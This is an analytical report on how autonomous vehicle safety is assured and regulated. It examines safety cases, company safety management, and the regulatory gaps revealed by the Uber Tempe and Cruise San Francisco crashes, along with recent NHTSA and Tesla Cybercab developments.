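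A developer that follows UL 4600 builds a safety case, and an assessor checks whether it is thorough enough. The standard does not set a pass mark, such as a maximum crash rate, so the developer has to justify the level of risk it accepts. Wagner and Carlan (2024), who work at the safety company Edge Case Research, write in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that safety cases have become a best practice for autonomous vehicles since UL 4600 came out. They published their framework to help developers build such cases.

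UL 4600 would not have covered Uber's testing in Tempe. Beuse and Lieu point out that its writers deliberately left out road tests of prototypes supervised by a human operator. Aurora therefore had to add its own claims about operators. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, covers the selection, training and oversight of test operators in a separate best practice.

Cruise's driverless service was much closer to what the standard covers. An assessor checking whether its safety case was thorough could have asked how Cruise had analysed the danger of moving after a collision. Whether the question exposed a gap would have depended on the assessor's judgement and access to Cruise's engineers, because a safety case can mention collisions without considering a person under the car.

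The same problem limits any comparison of Uber's framework with UL 4600, a standard Uber did not claim to meet. Comparing them claim by claim can show which subjects Uber left out, but not whether it had good evidence on those it included. A framework could cover every topic in the standard with claims as vague as "functions appropriately".

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since added its own technical specification on the safety of automated driving systems, which *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) lists as ISO/TS 5083, from 2025. Developers now have more guidance on how to build a safety case than Uber had in 2018, but they still have to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

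### Aurora's case for driverless trucks

Aurora builds each safety case by selecting the claims that apply to a particular vehicle and use, which it calls tailoring. Aurora (2022) reported about 200 claims in its case for testing with an operator on public roads and almost 500 in its case for operating without one. A case for driverless vehicles that customers own and run would have about 550. Aurora assigns each claim to a team that must produce the evidence, then assesses whether it is enough. A board of senior leaders decides whether to approve the case.

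When Aurora prepares to remove the operator, it drops the claims about hiring, training and monitoring operators and adds claims about what the vehicle must do without one. Beuse and Lieu give the example of stopping safely after detecting a fault. But operators also do things nobody wrote down, such as keeping the car still after feeling an impact. A developer that drops the claims about operators therefore needs to study everything they did, including how they handled situations where the vehicle had no fault.

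More claims do not necessarily make an argument stronger. If a safety case depends on 500 claims, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, the probability that all are true is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Real claims are not independent, since one overlooked hazard can undermine several of them, and a false claim will not always make the vehicle dangerous. But the calculation shows why, once its vehicles are on the road, a developer also has to look for signs that its safety case is wrong. Aurora covers this under "continuously improving", where it claims to measure and analyse indicators of safety.

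Aurora had committed to completing a strong, evidence-based argument before putting a driverless product on the road. It released a *Driverless Safety Report* in March 2025. That spring it declared its safety case for driverless trucks complete and began commercial trips in Texas with nobody driving.

Aurora went significantly further than Uber, which tested on public roads in 2018 without a formal safety plan. Aurora publicly tied its launch to a list of claims, but it wrote those claims itself, gathered the evidence and decided when the evidence was sufficient. Outsiders can confirm that Aurora said it had finished, but they would need to see the evidence to judge whether that was justified.

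### Waymo's release criteria and outside audits

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) announced a paper on the twelve criteria that the company applies before important software updates, new vehicles and expansion into new areas. The criteria cover whether the system meets its requirements, performs well where it will operate, deals with known risks and has monitoring to catch new ones. A steering committee and a safety board take part in deciding whether the cars are ready.

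Checking again before each major change addresses a weakness of a one-time safety case. A software update can make old evidence irrelevant, and a new city may have hazards that the first did not. Waymo also compares its predictions with what happens after release, which may reveal that a criterion was too lenient.

Waymo says it keeps the remaining risk in line with targets it sets in advance, but the announcement doesn't give the targets, so an outsider cannot tell how strict the criteria are. Waymo writes that the industry has no consensus on how a company should establish that it is ready, and it offers its own approach as a model. To use it as one, other companies would also benefit from knowing where Waymo sets the limits.

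In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited the programme that manages its safety case. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for writing claims, finding evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed the policies. They found that the programme followed the AVSC's best practice for assessing safety cases and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. The announcement does not mention UL 4600.

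This is process evidence in Aurora's sense. An audit like this could have revealed how far Uber's practice fell short of its written policies. But a company can follow an excellent procedure and still overlook a hazard. The audit Waymo describes covered how the company manages its safety case, and Waymo does not report that the auditors tested the car or repeated Waymo's calculations.

TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, including training, and spent several days watching the staff at work. It confirmed that the programme followed the AVSC's best practice. Waymo stresses that the car remains in control at all times and does not rely solely on what its remote staff tell it, which protects the car from a bad instruction or a lost connection. After a collision, however, it matters most whether the car waits for the staff before it moves, and Waymo's announcement does not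 address this.

*Assessing a Safety Case*, by Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues at Waymo, describes a way to assess how well the evidence supports each claim, starting from the bottom of the argument. This addresses the main weakness of a public framework, which is that readers can see the claims but not the support for them. The method would help outsiders more if Waymo published the results of applying it to some of its own claims.

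### What an outsider can conclude

Aurora shares only the top four levels of its framework. Developers generally keep the more detailed claims, the evidence and the reasons for their final decisions private. They have some good reasons, because test results can reveal trade secrets and a description of a cybersecurity weakness could help an attacker. Beuse and Lieu nevertheless write that every company in the industry "should openly share their safety case", which is more than Aurora has done with its own. They also warn that a legal requirement to have a safety case could turn a useful exercise into box-ticking.

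They suggest a detailed report that explains the argument and its most important evidence, so readers don't have to go through thousands of documents. This would be a sensible compromise if the company included unfavourable results and the limits it had set for itself. A report that contained only successful tests would have the same problem as a self-assessment.

An outsider who has only the framework can learn which subjects a developer considers important and look for missing ones. After a crash, investigators can also check whether the developer kept the promises in it. An audit adds some assurance that the developer follows its own procedures. Neither the framework nor the audit establishes that a particular car is acceptably safe, or that the developer would have foreseen the danger of a car dragging someone.

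Thomas suggested a better test in 2019, when he asked Uber to show in detail how it would meet one of its hardest goals. A developer could do this for movement after a collision by publishing its rule, its test results and the failure rate it considers acceptable. Outside engineers could then check that part of the argument from the claim down to the evidence.

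## Who inside these companies could stop unsafe operation?

At both Uber and Cruise, the people who noticed a danger generally lacked the power to act on it. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the company's self-driving unit, ATG, had nobody whose only job was to judge whether its road testing was safe. The head of operations was also the safety manager. Cruise had safety staff in 2023, but its chief executive and chief operating officer made the most important decisions after that year's crash.

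### The four parts of a safety management system

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's standing arrangements for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The US Federal Aviation Administration promotes a four-part version that other transport industries have adopted. The NTSB found weaknesses in all four parts at ATG.

| Part | Purpose | ATG before the crash | ATG after the crash |
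|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Set out methods and responsibilities | No safety plan or safety division | A separate safety department with an experienced head |
| Risk management | Decide what controls each risk needs | Removed the second operator and switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing either | Two operators in each car, and Volvo's braking left on |
| Safety assurance | Check that the controls work and look for new risks | Managers rarely watched video of operators | Cameras report inattention to a supervisor |
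| Safety promotion | Train staff and communicate with them | Operators did not sign the phone policy individually | Operators sign each policy and retrain every year |

The parts should work as a loop. A company identifies a risky behavior, such as operators using their phones, and bans it. It then checks whether the ban works and adds another control if it doesn't. ATG never completed this loop. It removed the second operator from its cars during the same months that it caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban.

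### Uber's organisation before the crash

ATG's head of operations was also responsible for safety, despite having no experience in safety management. These roles conflicted when Uber switched to one operator per car. Uber treated the switch as an operational decision, so the manager responsible for operations should also have asked whether it was safe. An independent safety manager might have approved the switch too, but would have had less reason to want it.

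ATG had people working on the safety of its technology. An NTSB factual report lists Noah Zych, who represented Uber in the investigation, as ATG's head of system safety. But ATG had no dedicated manager for the risks of testing that technology on public roads.

ATG had a list of core values instead of a safety plan. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, they included "We have a bias for action and accountability" and "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter". These values don't help a test manager decide when to keep a car off the road, though they may suit a company that writes apps.

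The NTSB also documented how ATG rewarded and disciplined its operators. Using a phone while operating a car was a "critical" infraction, which was supposed to lead to dismissal, but ATG kept and retrained half of the operators it caught. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Tempe crash, had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber based the reward on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measured whether she watched the road.

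ATG encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, and nobody ever reported Vasquez. This was weak evidence that she followed them, because from late October 2017 no colleague was in the car to see what she did.

Random video checks could have filled this gap with little staff time. If managers had checked a random 5% of trips, an operator who used a phone on every trip would have had about a 98% chance of being checked at least once in 73 trips, the number Vasquez had completed on this route. With all 40 Tempe cars on the road, watching 5% of the video would have taken two people, and the centre had 16 supervisors. It is unclear whether Vasquez had streamed television on earlier trips, because investigators found no sign that Uber had reviewed any video of her.

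Accounts of Uber's drug testing differ. IEEE Spectrum reported, from documents that investigators released before their final report, that Uber admitted it had never carried out any tests. The final report calls the testing sporadic. Vasquez's supervisor reached the scene soon after the crash but never asked her to take the required test. Investigators ruled out drugs as a factor in how she drove. The missing tests still matter because drug testing was one of the easiest safety rules to follow, and nobody at ATG enforced it.

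### A manager's warning

Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing operations, reportedly emailed executives about the programme's safety on 13 March 2018, five days before the crash. The Information, a technology news site, published the email that December. Gizmodo reported that Miller sent it to Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit; Jon Thomason, its vice president of software; and five other executives and lawyers.

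Miller warned of "poor behavior" among operators, some of whom appeared to lack proper training or vetting, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). He proposed putting a second person back in each car and wrote that the unit needed to work on "establishing a culture rooted in safety".

The email seems well supported. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that The Information verified the email's claims with current and former Uber employees. One of Miller's figures is harder to confirm. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes him as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", which would mean about 14 cases in one month. Uber's records show only 37 crashes and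 incidents in about 18 months, but they cover only cars that the software was driving. Miller may have included damage from manual driving, in which case his figure could be accurate but would not be a crash rate for the software.

Miller's proposal matters more than the figure because it asked for a safeguard that Uber had removed five months earlier and restored after the crash. The executives had only five days to respond. That is little time to redesign a test programme but enough to pause one, as Uber did in every city the day after Herzberg died.

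Miller apparently had no power to order a pause. He was about to leave for another job, which may have made it easier to write so bluntly, but a company that relies on departing employees for its frankest warnings will get them late.

### What Uber changed

The outside review that Uber commissioned after the crash recommended a safety management system (SMS), senior managers for operational safety and for training, and unannounced checks on operators. Uber created a safety department under a new head with long experience in safety management. It moved the operational safety and training teams out of operations and into this department, so the people checking the operators no longer worked for the person responsible for keeping the cars running. It also made these teams independent of the teams that developed and tested the software.

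Uber also addressed operator fatigue, which its earlier policies had barely covered. It had allowed operators to drive for up to 10 hours, and in a February 2018 memo it had reminded supervisors to let tired operators go home. The new limit was four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two.

Another new policy, "concern reporting", let any ATG employee report a problem and request a suspension of testing. This would have given Miller a formal way to raise his warning. But someone else still decided whether to suspend testing, so the policy's value depended on who received the requests and how quickly they had to answer.

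Uber later updated its public safety report to describe new safety management procedures and an independent Safety and Responsibility Advisory Board, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*. Outside advisers can ask questions that employees avoid, but they are less useful in an emergency, when someone has to decide within minutes.

In May 2019 ATG told investigators that it expected to have the full SMS in place by 2024. That November the NTSB asked ATG, in recommendation H-19-52, to complete the system with at least the four standard parts. The agency thought the organisational changes might bring more long-term benefit than the changes to the software or to operator supervision.

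Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora in December 2020, long before the promised date. In June 2021, Aurora (2021) published an interview with Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman. The interview described the recommendation as recently closed with the rating "Exceeds Recommended Action". Sumwalt said that only five other highway safety recommendations had received this rating since 2010, and he praised ATG for setting up an SMS and promoting the idea to the rest of the industry.

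The NTSB's summary of its investigations instead gives the closing date as 26 April 2024. But an interview from 2021 already describes the recommendation as closed, so the agency had almost certainly closed it by then, and the 2024 date may reflect a later change to its records.

The earlier date means the NTSB was satisfied about three years before Uber had expected to finish. ATG may have worked faster than planned. In FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*, a company representative said the aviation-style system was already in place. But setting up an SMS takes less time than showing that it works, and the sale put another company in charge before ATG had run the finished system for long. Aurora kept some of the same leadership, and in 2023 it made Nat Beuse, Uber's former head of safety, its chief safety officer.

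### Who could keep Cruise's cars off the road?

Cruise had a safety management system (SMS) before its crash. In its annual report for 2022, which the law firm Quinn Emanuel quotes in the report that Cruise filed, GM promised that safety would be "the gating metric" as Cruise expanded, supported by this system. There is little record of who at Cruise could have stopped the expansion on safety grounds. The outside investigations did not cover Cruise's safety processes, so they do not explain who decided to remove the operators from the cars or whether a safety leader could have refused.

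Koopman argues that Cruise removed the operators from its cars too early, and that the decision seems to have had more to do with business and publicity than with safety. He points to the many times that driverless cars had already interfered with emergency crews. He infers the motive without citing any internal record of the decision. His case for putting the operators back does not depend on motive, because Cruise knew about those incidents before October 2023 and a person at the wheel could have moved a stopped car out of the way.

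The clearest evidence of who had authority at Cruise comes from the day after the crash, when safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet, and Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it. The staff may have agreed, but the executives who made the decision were also responsible for growing the business, much as Uber's head of operations had been responsible for both testing and safety.

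Control over press statements was much clearer. One employee recalled Vogt telling colleagues that he wanted to approve every video and media statement, and that "nothing would be shared or done" without him. Nobody was similarly in charge of finding out what the car had done, and Quinn Emanuel concluded that there was "no captain of the ship".

### Why the crisis team learned about the dragging so late

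Remote assistance staff connected to the car while it was still dragging the woman, but for several reasons the crisis team did not learn about the dragging until more than six hours later.

Cruise first rated the crash "Sev-1", one level below its most serious rating, at 9:49 p.m., and raised it to "Sev-0" at about 11:30. The rating determined how many people Cruise alerted. About 20 people were in the online "war room" at first, and Cruise paged up to 200 more when it raised the rating.

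Koopman takes Sev-1 to mean a minor collision and traces the label to the remote staff, who had described the crash as minor. He considers this unexplained, because both the remote staff and the staff at the scene knew someone was seriously hurt.

The label may have come from the car, though the published evidence is inconclusive. The car's software estimated the severity of each collision, and in San Francisco it chose a milder response than a frontal impact would have required. Notes from Cruise's preparation for its meeting with NHTSA link the label to that response, describing a "minor collision, so design response is a permissible lane pullover". If the remote staff were repeating the software's category, the same error affected both the car's response and the judgment of the people who were supposed to catch its errors.

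The remote staff were contractors in Arizona, while the crisis team was in San Francisco. According to the report Cruise filed, there is no sign that anyone from the company asked the remote staff what they had seen until an internal review on 10 and 12 October. Matt Wood, the engineer who told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 a.m., worked it out from technical data in the remote assistance centre's system. Koopman points out that the crisis team had to find this data itself, when the centre should have passed it on. He recommends a response plan that specifies what the remote staff must report and to whom, with a log of every message.

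The contractor who photographed the trail of blood also had important evidence, but Cruise told him to bring his phone to its offices instead of posting the images in the usual channel. He believed this was to protect the injured woman's privacy. That was a reasonable aim, but someone could have phoned him to ask what he had seen without compromising her privacy.

Cruise did have a written playbook for its most serious incidents. It assigned roles to an incident commander, the crisis team and senior leaders, and divided the work into phases:

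1. Identify the incident and mobilise staff.
2. Stabilise the scene.
3. Assess the issues and decide on the next steps.
4. Manage the recovery over the following weeks.

At least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that Cruise "aborted" the playbook because it was "too manually intensive", and the firm thought other facts supported this. A company can find out in a practice run whether a plan takes too much work to follow in an emergency. Koopman recommends regular practice and notes that the published account doesn't mention any.

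Without the playbook, more than 200 employees joined and left the war room, where the focus quickly shifted to press coverage. Vogt and West then disbanded the crisis team less than 24 hours after the crash, although the playbook included weeks of recovery. Some employees proposed a smaller team that would keep meeting. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, supported the idea, but nobody carried it out. Cruise had no crisis team when it sent NHTSA its second incomplete report.

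### What real authority requires

The law firm Quinn Emanuel recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer, together with a regulatory lawyer, approve every crash report before Cruise sent it to regulators. It also proposed a small regulatory team reporting directly to the chief executive, with oversight from the board. Cruise appointed a chief safety officer in 2024. The recommended approval power would have made an incomplete report less likely, but it would not necessarily have included the authority to stop cars from operating.

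To stop unsafe operation, a safety officer first needs a reporting line that bypasses the managers whose plans they are checking. Each person in between may soften a warning or leave it out. If serious warnings have to go through four people, and each independently passes on 80% of them, about 41% reach the top. A safety officer who can go directly to the board can also report a problem with the chief executive's own decision.

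The officer also needs a veto. Sumwalt told Aurora that "safety always needs a seat at the table", but other executives can outvote a safety officer who has only a seat. A company could let any of several named people stop the fleet immediately, and require the safety officer's approval to start it again. The main objection is that needless stops strand passengers and delay testing, and an officer who orders too many will lose colleagues' support. A short automatic review would limit the disruption, since the company could restart within hours if the concern proved unfounded.

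A safety officer needs control over what goes onto the road as well as the power to stop cars already there. The officer should have been able to refuse Uber's change to one operator and Cruise's removal of operators, and should also be able to refuse major software updates, higher speeds and new cities. Aurora's board of senior leaders approves its safety cases, and Waymo's steering committee and safety board take part in deciding when its cars are ready. These arrangements are more formal than Uber's were in 2018. How much they protect the public depends on whether the members responsible for safety can block a launch that everyone else supports.

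Zoox paused its driverless service after one of its cars moved beside a fallen scooter rider in 2025, so someone at the company was willing and able to stop the cars. But it is easier to decide to pause after an injury than before one, when the only reason to do so is a warning like Miller's.

Workers who raise concerns need protection too, including contractors, who are often the first to see a problem and may be the easiest to dismiss. Cruise's remote staff and the photographer at the scene were contractors. A company can test its protection by checking how many concerns came from contractors, how many led to a change, and what happened to the people who raised them.

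### Do these systems reduce harm?

The best-known evidence for safety management systems comes from aviation. Sumwalt told Aurora that after a fatal crash in February 2009, US airlines carried about six billion passengers over nine years before another passenger died in an accident. He credits these systems with helping airlines anticipate their risks.

This impressive record does not isolate the effect of an SMS, because airlines also improved their training, aircraft and warning systems over the years. Airlines also already had decades of experience with crashes, while self-driving companies have much less experience and often change the software that does the driving. An SMS may help these companies more than it helped airlines, because they have more to discover, or less, because they have fewer past failures to learn from.

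The NTSB makes a stronger claim about Uber, that an SMS "would have addressed all the issues that presented a safety risk" during its testing. This is plausible for the supervision of operators, and also for the software's failure to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks, because engineers would have learned through a working SMS what ATG's operators already knew about jaywalking. But "all" is too strong, because a company that uses an SMS to look for hazards can still overlook one, especially one that has never occurred before.

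Critics also object that an SMS can become paperwork, with staff completing forms while managers make the real decisions elsewhere. Both companies give this objection some support. Their documents would have satisfied an auditor who checked only that they existed, but Uber rarely followed its drug-testing policy, and Cruise, which had an SMS, abandoned its playbook on the night it was most needed.

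A better audit would look for decisions that the system changed. The auditor could ask about the last launch a safety officer delayed, the last test stopped because an employee raised a concern, and the last control managers replaced because checks showed it wasn't working.

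## What can a permitting authority check for itself?

An authority can inspect cars and watch tests, but it learns about a fleet's everyday driving mostly from records the developer owns. Arizona did not require a permit when Uber tested there in 2018. In 2023, California required Cruise to hold permits from two agencies, but both still relied on Cruise for most of their information about its cars.

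### Arizona's rules

When Uber began testing in Arizona, the state regulated automated vehicles under a 2015 executive order by Governor Doug Ducey. The order's only operating rule was that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, should direct the car's movement if necessary. The order also set up an oversight committee, which met twice. IEEE Spectrum reported that a committee representative told investigators that many other states' laws "stifled innovation and did not substantially increase safety". Neither the committee nor the state's transportation and public safety departments had collected any safety information from developers.

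Ducey issued another order on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the Tempe crash. Companies testing cars with nobody inside now had to state in writing that the cars met federal standards or had an exemption, and that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition (MRC). They could send this statement up to 60 days after testing began, and the state had no process for checking it. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it did not have to send one.

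Arizona therefore had no data on the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in which Uber's software was driving. These happened across five test locations, two of them in Arizona, and the NTSB gives no separate figure for the state. Reports on them would probably not have revealed the danger to pedestrians, since in 33 cases another vehicle had hit the test car. It would have been more useful for an official to request the results of Uber's video checks on operators, which showed that 18 had broken the company's phone ban.

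The NTSB made three recommendations about state permits:

- **H-19-49** asked Arizona to require an application from developers, with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators.
- **H-19-50** asked Arizona to have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit.
- **H-19-51** asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to tell the other states about the crash and encourage them to do the same. In June 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing automated vehicles.

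Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but did not change its rules for anyone else. In November 2019, another developer could still have tested there as Uber had. A 2021 state law put the rules for driverless cars into statute. It requires a written statement and a plan for how police should deal with the cars, but not an expert review of the developer's safety plan.

Pennsylvania responded more directly with guidance in July 2018, which officials said the Tempe crash had significantly influenced. For tests above 25 mph, a developer needs either two people in the car or extra training for a lone operator. Officials can ask how many people will be in the car even if they don't understand neural networks. The permit is voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state had obtained one by November 2019, and all used two operators.

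### California's two permits

California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with an operator, testing without one, and deploying cars for public use. To test without an operator, a company must first test extensively in controlled conditions that closely resemble the roads it plans to use. To deploy its cars, it must certify that it has tested them and is satisfied that they are safe. The DMV can ask for more information before it decides.

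The CPUC, which decides whether a company may charge passengers, required a passenger safety plan and regular data on trips, but relied largely on the DMV to judge how safely the cars drove. The DMV in turn relied heavily on Cruise's own tests.

In 2023, Cruise asked the CPUC to let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, instead of only at night in part of the city. The city's transport and fire officials objected, partly because driverless cars kept interfering with firefighters' work. The city wanted the service to expand gradually and the companies to report more data, particularly on cars that stopped in traffic without hitting anything.

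The CPUC approved the expansion by three votes to one on 10 August, before it could measure how safe the existing service was. John Reynolds, a commissioner who voted in favour, acknowledged that the CPUC did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but said he believed the technology could make roads safer.

One week later, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck on its way to an emergency, and the passenger went to hospital. The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet to no more than 50 driverless cars during the day and 150 at night while the DMV investigated. Cruise agreed. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October, 75 days after the CPUC's vote.

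San Francisco was right that the regulators needed more data, but its complaints were mostly about cars that stopped and did not move again. They did not predict the dragging in October, when a car that should have stayed still moved. If the regulators had acted only on the complaints, they might have pressed Cruise to clear the road faster, which would have made that danger worse.

### Who controls the evidence?

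A developer owns the cars' logs and video, and employs the people who understand them. It can also influence the measures that regulators use. California required companies to report every year how often an operator or the system disengaged the automation during testing. The NTSB noted a criticism that this rewards the wrong behaviour. A developer can report fewer disengagements than a more cautious one by letting its software continue closer to its limits.

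Even a recording rule can miss the most important moments. California law required automated cars to save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, but set no minimum for afterwards. Cruise's 45-second video did show the dragging, but the DMV had to ask for a copy.

A developer can give a regulator the wrong impression with accurate records by choosing which ones to show. Suppose a car responds badly in 2% of the minor collisions in its logs. An official who picks 150 of those collisions at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad response. The official may find none if the company picks the 150.

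The DMV learned from another government agency that the Cruise car had moved again. After every serious crash, a permitting authority could inexpensively check the company's account by calling the police and firefighters who were there and comparing it with theirs. They may know where the injured person was and whether the car moved, though they won't know what the software was doing.

### Federal crash reports

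The main federal source of information is NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver assistance systems. The order relies on NHTSA's legal power to demand reports from manufacturers. NHTSA has amended it three times, and the second amendment was in force when the Cruise car hit the woman. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) explains that this amendment introduced a five-day deadline for reporting some less serious crashes.

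The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. The table shows how it changed the rules for automated driving systems.

| Subject | Rule in October 2023 | Rule since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a death, someone taken to hospital or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Updates on those crashes | After ten days | Within a month of learning something important and new on certain points |
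| Minor crashes | Report all of them monthly | Report monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car hit something |
| Months with no crashes | Confirm that there was nothing to report | No report |

NHTSA defends these changes in *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, its 2026 request to continue the reporting for three more years. It says the one-day deadline forced companies to have staff available at weekends, even though the agency often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA adds that most companies contact it directly after a particularly serious crash anyway.

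Cruise contacted NHTSA directly, but officials left the meeting without learning about the dragging. A written report is better than a conversation because the company has to check it and can be prosecuted for falsifying it. A five-day deadline might have helped in that case by giving Cruise's staff time to find out what had happened. Losing the ten-day update matters more, because the update gave companies a fixed date for reviewing their first account.

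The new threshold for minor crashes could also hide a pattern of rear-end crashes. Under the current rules, Uber would not have to report the crashes in which another vehicle hit its test car, if they caused little damage and no serious injury. But cars that are often hit from behind may be braking too hard, and NHTSA began investigating Cruise's braking after only three reports of rear-end crashes.

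In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticised the new exceptions and said that NHTSA had not meaningfully addressed companies' failure to report crashes. This is a real concern, because NHTSA was separately investigating why Tesla had apparently failed to report crashes promptly, according to ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026).

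The order covers only crashes, so a company does not have to report a car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything. According to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), NHTSA's head said in July 2026 that there was a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles. Popa (2026) reported in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* that the agency gave developers until the end of the month to present solutions. San Francisco had asked for data on this problem three years earlier.

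### Checks that depend less on the developer

An authority could also select records itself, appoint an outside assessor or watch the car being tested. The table gives a judgement of whether each measure would have revealed the danger before the crash.

| Measure | Uber's inattentive operators | Cruise's pullover with someone underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | Unlikely, because inattention usually causes no crash | Unlikely, because Cruise had reported no earlier pedestrian injury |
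| Records the authority selects | Yes, from video of the operators | Possibly, from the cars' responses to minor collisions |
| An outside assessor | Probably, by asking how often managers watched the video | Only if the assessor thought of the danger |
| Tests the authority watches | No, because operators behave better when an official is present | Yes, if one test put a dummy under the car |

Direct access to records is the most flexible option but also the most demanding, because the authority needs engineers who can interpret the data and has to protect passengers' privacy and the company's trade secrets. It could reduce this burden by requesting records of only certain events, such as every contact with a person and a random sample of hard-braking incidents.

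Outside assessors bring expertise that a state agency may lack, but an assessor who depends on developers for future work has a reason to be lenient. Cruise paid both firms that investigated its crash, and Waymo announced the results of its own audits. The authority could instead choose the assessor and charge the developer a fee, though few people have the necessary skills and most of them have probably worked in the industry.

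Watching a test gives an authority evidence that the developer cannot edit. The authority should choose the situations itself and keep some secret, because a company can adjust its software to pass a test it knows about. Tests are best at revealing common failures. If a car stays still in 30 trials with a dummy underneath, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Thirty trials would catch a rule that always makes the car pull over, but could miss a rare error in detecting people.

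Penalties can make companies more honest in the evidence they submit. A company that expects to get away with a false statement nine times out of ten will be deterred only if the fine is more than ten times what it would gain. The CPUC's maximum fine of $112,500 came to less than $120 for each of the 950 vehicles in Cruise's November 2023 recall. Losing a permit is a much more serious threat. But companies may respond to heavy penalties by saying as little as possible, so the law should also punish them for withholding important facts.

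An authority can also restrict a company to a small fleet, low speeds or limited hours at first, and relax these limits as evidence accumulates. This reduces the harm from undiscovered faults, but it also slows learning. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, 50 cars need four years to cover 10 million miles, while 400 cars need six months. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco might happen only once every 10 million miles or more. A small fleet may never encounter such a problem, so completing each stage without a serious crash is not enough reason to expand. The authority also needs test results or records about rare dangers.

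### The case against heavier review

The industry's best argument is that delay can lead to deaths. If automated cars are safer than human drivers, every month of review means more people travelling with a more dangerous driver. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a company with a long record on similar roads. For a new system it is circular, because the review is supposed to establish whether the cars are safer.

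It is also unclear how much state reviews improve safety. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured the effect of state rules, and that California's and Pennsylvania's approaches might not be the best. Arizona's committee therefore had reason for its doubts about other states' laws, but it could have collected basic information without copying any of them.

The paperwork for crash reports is modest. NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year complying with its reporting order, down from 31,319. That is about ten full-time jobs across the industry, down from 16. Reviewing a complete safety case would take both the company and the authority far more work, so burden is a stronger objection there. An authority could reduce that work by concentrating on a few serious dangers, such as inattentive operators or a car moving after it hits someone.

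### Tesla's Cybercab and Zoox's exemption

Zoox and Tesla have taken different routes to putting cars without a steering wheel or pedals on American roads. Zoox asked NHTSA for an exemption from the federal standards and received it in July 2026. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) called it the first commercial exemption for a driverless car. Tesla certified that its two-seat Cybercab met all the standards that applied to it, and began offering rides in Austin, Texas, on 3 September.

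NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. It covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to the opening document, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency wanted to examine the data behind the certification and how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that certain standards did not apply. One of those standards requires a foot control for the brakes, which the Cybercab does not have. According to DaSilva's *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (2026), Tesla holds that the rules on manual controls do not apply to the car.

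Tesla certified its own car, which is the normal procedure in the United States (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Tesla can argue that a brake pedal is useless in a car with no driver, and NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement for such cars. But Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the agency had begun work on eight changes to its standards and said the existing ones would apply until it finished. Until then, a company has to follow the current rules even if it is right that one of them is outdated.

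On 10 September, NHTSA sent Tesla a special order with 21 requests for information, which Tesla had to answer under oath. Tesla could be fined up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). That is roughly 65 times the combined penalties Cruise paid to regulators and prosecutors. In two of the requests, NHTSA asked which standards Tesla believes do not apply, and whether Tesla used temporary controls to certify the Cybercab, which could conflict with a rule against disabling required safety equipment.

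Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA moved the deadline from 30 September to 30 October. The public version of Tesla's reply contains only one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) describes the exchange. NHTSA can still use the full reply to check Tesla's claims, but without it, independent engineers and the cities where the cars drive cannot check whether NHTSA's eventual decision is reasonable.

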